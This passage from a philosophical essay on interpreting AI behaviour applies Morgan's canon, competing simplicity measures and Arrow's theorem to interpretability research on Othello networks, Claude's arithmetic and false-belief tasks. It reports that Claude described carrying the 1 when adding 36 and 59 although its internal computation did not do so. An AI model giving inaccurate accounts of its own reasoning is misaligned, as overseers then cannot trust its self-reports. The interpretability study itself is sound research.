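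Another version of the network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, looks much less coherent. Cao and colleagues cite experiments by Vafa and colleagues in which the network accepted a move after one sequence but rejected the same move after a different sequence that led to the same board. Most of its games were invalid when the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that it had learned common sequences of moves without learning the board.

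A similar conclusion about another network turned out to be wrong. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on random routes through Manhattan, and it chose legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But the map they reconstructed from its routes looked little like the real streets, and they concluded that the network was far from having learned them.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a highly accurate map inside this network. They could read nearly all of the map's 4,516 intersections from the network's activity. When they changed the recorded position to an intersection next to the destination, the network next took the turn that led from there to the destination. The features for different intersections overlap, so on long and unusual routes the network can confuse its true position with another and take a turn that is legal only at the other. Strengthening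 the signal for the true position made illegal turns much less likely.

Anyone who had applied Morgan's canon to the routes would have denied that the network had a map. The championship Othello network may be a similar case, since Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes misread only about 9 per cent of the board's squares. The evidence for a board also comes from more than one architecture. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the original network learned a hidden model of the board and the rules. These findings don't show whether that model uses one procedure or hundreds of rules.

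### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59, but it had not done so. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation with a replacement model, which imitates Claude using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They followed how these features influenced one another, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

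In the path that estimates the size of the answer, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. In the last-digit path, which is a memorised table of one-digit sums, a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 leads to "ends in 5". The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than five.

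The same last-digit feature is active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where Claude has to predict the year. The volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the path is a general method and not part of a stored answer to 36 + 59. However, Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures a small fraction of what the model does.

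Suppose we knew only that Claude gets such sums right. It might have stored the answer to every sum, used the parallel paths, or carried the 1 as it claimed. We can estimate the description length of each method by writing it as tables and ignoring the instructions for using them. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, and storing all their sums takes about 76,000 bits. Carrying needs the 100 one-digit sums, which take about 425 bits. The parallel paths need the last digits of those one-digit sums and a table of approximate sums. If that table groups the numbers in fives, its estimate of a sum is never off by more than four, and the two tables take about 2,400 bits.

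Counting distinct processes gives a different order. Recalling stored sums needs one process, carrying needs two (adding digits and passing on the 1), and the parallel paths need three (estimating the size, finding the last digit and combining the results). Human likeness gives a third order. Carrying is the most human-like because people learn it at school. Recalling a sum comes next, since people memorise times tables, and the parallel paths come last because few people work out a rough size and an exact last digit at the same time. This last placing is debatable, since people do estimate.

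| Measure | Lower explanation of the Othello network | Lowest explanation of Claude's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Neither | None |
| Description length | One procedure, in a language with loops | Carrying |
| Number of distinct processes | One procedure | Stored sums |
| Human likeness | Local rules | Parallel paths |
| Formal class | Neither, because a game has at most 60 moves | None, for two-digit numbers |
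| Economy of prediction | Neither, because "it plays legal moves" fits both | None, because "it adds" fits all three |

Description length and the number of processes agree about Othello but disagree about addition, so we can't substitute one for the other. Human likeness disagrees with both in each case, much as it did with most of the other definitions for food-hiding jays.

Only human likeness ranks the parallel paths lowest, and Lindsey and colleagues did find parallel paths. This only weakly supports the measure, because it favours whichever explanation is least like human thought, whatever the network does. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Human likeness ranks a memorised link between Dallas and Austin as the lowest explanation of the answer "Austin". Claude did have a shortcut of this kind, but it also worked out that Dallas is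 in Texas and used that to find the capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

### A vote that goes round in a circle

If no single measure is clearly the right one, we might combine them by treating each measure's ranking as a vote. The three measures that rank all the explanations of Claude's addition give these orders.

| Measure | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
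|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Carrying | Parallel paths | Stored sums |
| Human likeness | Parallel paths | Stored sums | Carrying |
| Number of distinct processes | Stored sums | Carrying | Parallel paths |

Two of the three measures put carrying below the parallel paths, two put the parallel paths below stored sums, and two put stored sums below carrying. So whichever explanation we call lowest, a majority of the measures puts another one below it.

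The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a defect of majority voting. He was interested in how a society could combine its members' preferences. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, applied the result to science by treating each virtue of a theory, such as accuracy or simplicity, as a voter. Applied to measures of lowness, Arrow's four conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the method gives an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
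- Unanimity: if every measure puts one explanation below another, so does the overall ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: no measure gets its way every time it ranks one explanation below another.
- Independence: the overall order of two explanations depends only on how the measures order those two.

With three or more explanations, no method meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets the last three but fails to give a ranking in cases like Claude's addition. We could give two points for each lowest place and one for each middle place. This always gives a ranking, but in the addition case all three explanations get three points and tie. If new evidence then ruled out stored sums, carrying would beat the parallel paths by two measures to one. Removing a third explanation would have changed the ranking of the other two, which the independence condition forbids.

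The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists can weigh a theory's virtues in many reasonable ways, and that no neutral rule selects one. Okasha points out that Arrow's theorem suggests a worse problem, which is that there is no acceptable rule at all.

### Weights and scores

Giving the three measures different weights does not fix majority voting. If each has less than half of the total weight, any two still outvote the third and the circle remains. A measure with more than half determines the result of every comparison, which makes it a dictator. We also have to decide what counts as one measure. Okasha says Copernicus's astronomy was mathematically simpler than Ptolemy's but took just as much work to calculate with, so simplicity could have one vote or two, and the nine definitions of simplicity in animal psychology could have nine.

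The solution Okasha finds most attractive comes from another economist, Amartya Sen, and replaces rankings with scores. Akaike's criterion uses scores, and so does Bayesian reasoning, which multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability it gives the evidence. We also need some way to compare a gain on one measure with a loss on another. If the scores are never negative and have a natural zero, comparing percentage changes is enough.

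Description length and the number of processes both qualify. Multiplying them gives about 850 for carrying (425 × 2), 7,300 for the parallel paths and 76,000 for stored sums. Measuring length in bytes instead of bits would divide every result by eight and leave the order unchanged. Multiplying the measures avoids Arrow's problem but not Kuhn's, because nothing requires us to give the two measures equal importance. If we raise the number of processes to the fourth power before multiplying, stored sums fall below the parallel paths, and with the eighth power they become the lowest of the three.

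Human likeness has no obvious scale to multiply by. Stegenga (2015), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, argues that this is usual in science. For example, when biologists debated in the 1940s whether genes consisted of protein or DNA, neither theory had any parameters to count. Stegenga also thinks two virtues must share a scale before we can compare them. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, replies that we can compare percentage changes without a shared scale, but agrees that suitable scores are often unavailable.

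Even where scores exist, a formula for combining them needs a purpose. Akaike's formula estimates how well a model will predict new data, but nobody has identified anything that the product of description length and the number of processes would estimate.

Another possibility is to use grades, as reviewers of grant applications do. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes a shared vocabulary of grades as a way around Arrow's theorem. Similarly, in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, Boyer-Kassem (2026) proposes that a scientist grade each theory on each virtue and compare the middle grades. In the paper's example, an astronomer around 1600 grades Ptolemy's theory Good for accuracy, Good for consistency and Fair for simplicity, and Copernicus's theory Good, Bad and Very Good. Both have a middle grade of Good, but Ptolemy's theory ranks higher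 because its grades are closer together. If simplicity counts double, Copernicus's theory ranks higher.

We could grade explanations of Claude's addition in the same way, and this would always produce a ranking. But someone would have to decide how unlike human thought a method of addition must be to get the same grade as one that takes only 425 bits to describe. They would also still have to choose how much weight to give each measure.

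### Fewer rivals or fewer rankings

Arrow's theorem does not apply to a choice between two explanations, so a majority vote could settle whether the Othello network uses one procedure or many local rules. Description length and the number of processes would outvote human likeness, at least in a language with loops. But there are often more than two explanations. Networks can use several methods at once, as Claude did with Dallas, so a mixture of the two is usually a third possibility, and the chatbot's answer about Anna's keys already had four explanations.

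Arrow's theorem also assumes that the measures could rank the explanations in any order. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, argues that this assumption doesn't suit scientific theories. A theory's simplicity is fixed, since a theory with two parameters could not have had five and still been the same theory, whereas a voter can change her mind about a candidate. Okasha accepts this criticism but notes that versions of Arrow's theorem hold for smaller sets of possible rankings, and Morreau also finds that some of these versions still apply. In 2015 it was still partly unresolved whether there is always an acceptable rule for combining one fixed measure of simplicity with one variable measure of accuracy.

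Boyer-Kassem gives a practical reason to keep the assumption even if each theory's simplicity is fixed. Scientists want one rule for many sets of theories, and those sets will produce different rankings. Someone studying AI systems would similarly want one rule that worked for addition, Othello and stories about Anna.

The vote on Claude's addition would still fail if the rankings were fixed, because the three rankings that make it fail are the actual ones. If we only wanted a rule for this case, we could choose from several. No explanation is lower than another on all three measures, so unanimity doesn't exclude any of the six possible orders. Three of those orders each copy one of the measures, which makes that measure a dictator. The other three are acceptable, but each puts a different explanation lowest.

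A researcher can still defend using a single measure in a particular case. *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan's Canons* proposes treating claims about simplicity as local, and comparing conflicting claims by how well each is justified. A researcher who preferred carrying because of its short description would then need evidence that training tends to produce methods with short descriptions in the chosen language, and Claude's parallel paths count against such a tendency.

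## Does the study of AI behaviour need a ranking at all?

Researchers can usually choose between explanations of an AI system's behaviour by asking which one the evidence favours, without ranking them as higher or lower. Psychologists have used the name "Morgan's canon" for several different rules, so what researchers lose by giving up the ranking depends on what they wanted the canon for.

### Four versions of the canon

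In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the canon. The last column below shows how far each depends on an agreed order of faculties.

| Version | What a researcher does | What order it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Never explains behaviour by beliefs, desires or other internal mental states | Only a line between cognitive and non-cognitive explanations |
| Conservative | Accepts the lowest explanation that fits the data, at least for now | A full order of the available explanations |
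| Restraining | Accepts no explanation while a lower one still fits | An order between the favoured explanation and each rival |
| Cautionary | Remembers past mistakes, such as Clever Hans | Almost none |

The Prohibitive Canon was popular with behaviourists in the early twentieth century. It would rule out even the explanation that a chatbot gave its answer because it had a record of where Anna's keys are, since such a record is an internal representation. Fitzpatrick objects that whether a species has internal representations is a question for research, and that physicists also posit things they cannot observe directly, such as Higgs bosons.

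The Conservative Canon depends most on the ranking. In the vote on how Claude adds two numbers, each of the three explanations had another ranked below it, so there was no lowest one to accept. Under the Restraining Canon, none of the three could be accepted until evidence ruled one out. Morgan switched between these two versions, sometimes accepting the lower explanation and sometimes only withholding acceptance from the higher one.

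### Correcting for a bias

The usual argument for the canon is that people read too much into clever behaviour, so researchers need a rule to correct for this. Fitzpatrick replies that if the evidence doesn't distinguish between two explanations, a researcher can decline to accept either. That already prevents an overestimate. Accepting the lower explanation gives no further protection and risks an underestimate.

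A preference for lower explanations corrects for bias only if psychologists always err towards higher ones, just as subtracting a little from every reading corrects a set of scales only if it always reads too high. Psychologists have erred in both directions. Many once assumed, with little direct evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour.

A default can also discourage research. Karl von Frisch worked for decades before he could establish that honeybees tell each other where food is by dancing. Throughout that time, a lower explanation was available, that bees follow the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that nobody would have discovered the dance language if von Frisch had settled for that explanation.

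The Restraining Canon is less harmful but still one-sided, since it makes researchers rule out lower explanations before accepting a higher one, but not the reverse. Under Fitzpatrick's alternative, Evidentialism, researchers should accept an explanation, "whether this be lower or higher" on the psychological scale, only if the evidence gives them a reason to prefer it to its rivals. Any relevant evidence counts, including facts about an animal's brain or its close relatives. Researchers only have to show that the rivals are much less plausible, not that they are impossible, which scientists can almost never do.

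Four explanations fit the chatbot's answer about Anna, so under Evidentialism that answer alone is no reason to accept any of them. This is close to Sober's razor of silence.

### Deciding what to test first

Researchers who suspend judgement still have to decide which experiment to run next, and some kind of order among the possible explanations can help them decide. Halina suggests using Morgan's canon only in particular contexts. For example, associative learning occurs in nearly all vertebrates and in some invertebrates, including honeybees and cuttlefish. If researchers know that a species learns by association, they should rule out an associative explanation before crediting it with something like causal learning.

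This version needs no general scale, because the process considered first is one the animal is known to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* similarly lists independent empirical support among the good reasons for preferring one hypothesis to another. However, an animal that has a process may not have used it on this occasion, so the associative explanation still has to pass its own tests.

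Voudouris reserves simplicity for an earlier stage, when researchers are trying to think of explanations. This is hard, and research on memory in food-hiding jays had gone on for at least two decades before Brea and colleagues published their associative model. Voudouris argues that looking for simpler rivals narrows the search, because most measures of simplicity have a minimum, such as a process that needs no learning, while there is no obvious limit to how complicated an explanation can get.

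The conflicting definitions of simplicity become an advantage here, because each one suggests a different rival. For the question about Anna's keys:

- Ubiquity suggests that the chatbot copies a word from earlier in the story, since copying circuits are common.
- Computational simplicity suggests a rough rule, such as naming the first place mentioned.
- Representational simplicity suggests that it tracks where the keys have been but nothing about Anna.
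- Minimal experience suggests that it already has a general way of handling out-of-date information and needed little extra training to apply it to people.

A researcher can test each suggestion without deciding which is simplest. Voudouris thinks it is better if different researchers use different definitions.

### Do transformers have an equivalent of association?

The best candidate is the copying circuit described earlier, which researchers call an induction circuit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads, the attention heads that do the copying, in all eight small open models it examined. The best head in each model scored between 0.87 and 0.98, on a scale where a random head would score about 0.01.

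Experiments that disable parts of the network show that models use these circuits. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified a group of connected heads from the parameters alone. Disabling the group removed nearly all of the model's ability to copy from a repeated random sequence, and the result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) disabled the earlier heads that the induction heads rely on. In Pythia 1B, this cut correct copying in a synthetic test from 4.05 per cent to zero, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

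Copying explains only part of how models learn from a prompt, though. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate. When models had to learn a task from a few examples, disabling the function-vector heads did more damage than disabling the induction heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that the mechanism behind copying becomes more complex in larger models.

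The design of the network matters too. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. In one test, their main networks had four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the models copied better than the ordinary ones. Someone who follows Halina's advice should therefore check for the circuit in the model under study, as a biologist would check whether a particular species can be conditioned.

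### Testing the answer about Anna

An induction circuit could answer the question about Anna correctly without any information about what she saw. Suppose that in the story Anna "puts the keys in the drawer" and Ben later "moves them to the coat pocket", and the model has to complete "Anna looks for the keys in the". The words "the keys in the" have appeared once before, followed by "drawer", so the circuit can get the right answer by copying that word.

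In the first test, Anna stays and watches. The correct answer is now the coat pocket, but copying still gives the drawer. A researcher should also vary which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, so that a rule based on word order cannot succeed.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 passages with these controls to measure the probability that 41 open models assigned to each location. In 14 of the models, the probabilities depended reliably on whether the character had seen the move. The other 27 showed no reliable effect. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 82.7 per cent for people. Copying based on the order of mention cannot explain the effect in the 14 models.

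The same experiment revealed another shortcut. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". People often write "thinks" when a belief is doubtful or false, so a model could favour the original location because of the verb. This would make it more accurate on false-belief stories but less accurate when the character had seen the book being moved.

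Behavioural tests can rule out only the shortcuts that somebody thinks to test for. To find out what the model does instead, researchers have to change its internal activity. *Position* (2026) recommends this, and advises researchers to weaken any claim that goes beyond their evidence. Disabling the most obvious attention heads would not be enough to explain copying, because in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the five heads that researchers had identified by their behaviour accounted for only 60.8 per cent of the copying ability.

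Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, made an unusually specific prediction about internal activity. They gave Llama-3-70B stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story the right answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and in another it was "tea", the first. When they copied activity from the middle layers of the "tea" run into the "coffee" run, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the "coffee" story. The copied activity therefore stood for "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". Copying activity from later layers did produce "tea".

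Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback, because the model uses a stored label to look back and fetch a word. They say it differs fundamentally from induction, which doesn't place a copy of the label at the point where the model will use it. Ruling out induction would therefore leave another general retrieval process to consider.

### A photograph, a variable and a belief

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) compared three explanations of how language models succeed on false-belief stories: they memorised that kind of story, they have a mechanism specifically for beliefs, or they use a general way of tracking information. The main model studied was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

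Two controls involve no beliefs. In one, a photographer takes a picture of a food truck, the truck moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. In the other, a program changes a list after copying it. If the program uses `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps the old values, but if it uses `b = a`, `b` changes along with `a`. Like Anna's belief, the photograph and the copied list are out of date.

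The researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a matching prompt and measured how the answer shifted. Heads in layers 29 to 35 responded to whether the belief was out of date. The heads that retrieved the answer were mostly different ones, in layers 36 to 46. The pattern of effects in the first group was similar for beliefs, photographs and code, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.90.

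They also tested whether the signal from one task would work in another. They calculated the average difference in the model's activity between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, then added it to the relevant heads while the model read a story about beliefs. This moved the answer about as far as the signal from belief stories did, and the signal from code had about three quarters of the effect. The belief signal transferred less well to code, where it had only 36 per cent of the full effect.

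Evidentialism gives a different verdict on each explanation:

- **Memorised false-belief stories.** The evidence counts against this, because a store of such stories would not be expected to deal with Python lists. A very abstract template is still possible, since the prompts all had a regular structure.
- **A general signal for out-of-date information.** Researchers can accept this for Qwen on these tasks.
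- **Additional machinery specifically for beliefs.** Here they should suspend judgement. Sahin and colleagues did not find any, but they point out that this doesn't show there is none.

Someone following the Conservative Canon would deny the third. Brain scans show that a region in humans responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, so it makes sense to keep looking. A useful next step would be to test with stories that have three possible locations, or two characters who believe different things.

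Researchers could reach all of these verdicts without deciding whether a general signal is a higher or lower explanation than a memorised story. Now that they know Qwen has this signal, Halina would advise them to rule it out as an explanation next, before crediting Qwen with anything specific to minds. Retrieving a word from the story also turned out to be one step in the process, so "it only copies a word" and "it keeps track of what is out of date" are compatible explanations.

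### Do prior probabilities bring the ranking back?

A defender of the canon can object that Evidentialism only hides the ranking. To judge which explanation the evidence favours, we need some idea of how probable each was beforehand. If H is the higher explanation, L the lower one and E the evidence, then

P(H | E) / P(L | E) = [P(H) / P(L)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | L)]

If both explanations predict the evidence equally well, the last factor is 1 and the odds stay at their starting value, which may already favour one explanation. Carruthers, for example, argues that thinking about one's own thoughts is probably rare in nature because it is so demanding, so explanations that don't involve it have better starting odds. If this were true of lower explanations in every case, the method would be equivalent to the canon.

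Fitzpatrick accepts that background knowledge can favour a lower explanation. Fruit flies have tiny brains, so they probably don't think about their own thoughts. Chimpanzees are more likely to, because they are closely related to humans. These starting odds depend on the species and need their own evidence, so they don't support a general preference for lower explanations.

The starting odds of belief tracking also vary between language models. Trott and colleagues found that accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so it would be strange to give a model with 70 million parameters the same odds as one with 70 billion.

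A probability also carries more information than a default, which records only which explanation starts ahead and not by how much. Mikhalevich (2015), in *Experiment and Animal Minds*, proposes choosing the best-evidenced hypothesis as the default, instead of the most parsimonious one. Dacey, in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology*, considers this an improvement but objects that a hypothesis gets the same privilege whether it wins "by an inch or a mile". The margin affects which explanation is more probable after new evidence. Suppose a result is four times as probable under the higher explanation as under the lower one. Odds of 3 to 2 against the higher explanation would become 8 to 3 in its favour, but odds of 99 to 1 against it would still be about 25 to 1 against.

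Morgan's own reasoning can count as evidence in this way, because the two premises Clatterbuck and Sober identify may make a higher faculty less likely wherever they are true.

Researchers may disagree about the starting odds for a new model and have little evidence to settle the matter, but they can still agree on how far a result should move those odds. If a result is nine times as probable with belief tracking as without it, a sceptic who began at 9 to 1 against belief tracking should now be undecided. Someone who began undecided should now put the odds at 9 to 1 in favour, and might accept belief tracking. Only more evidence could bring them to agree.
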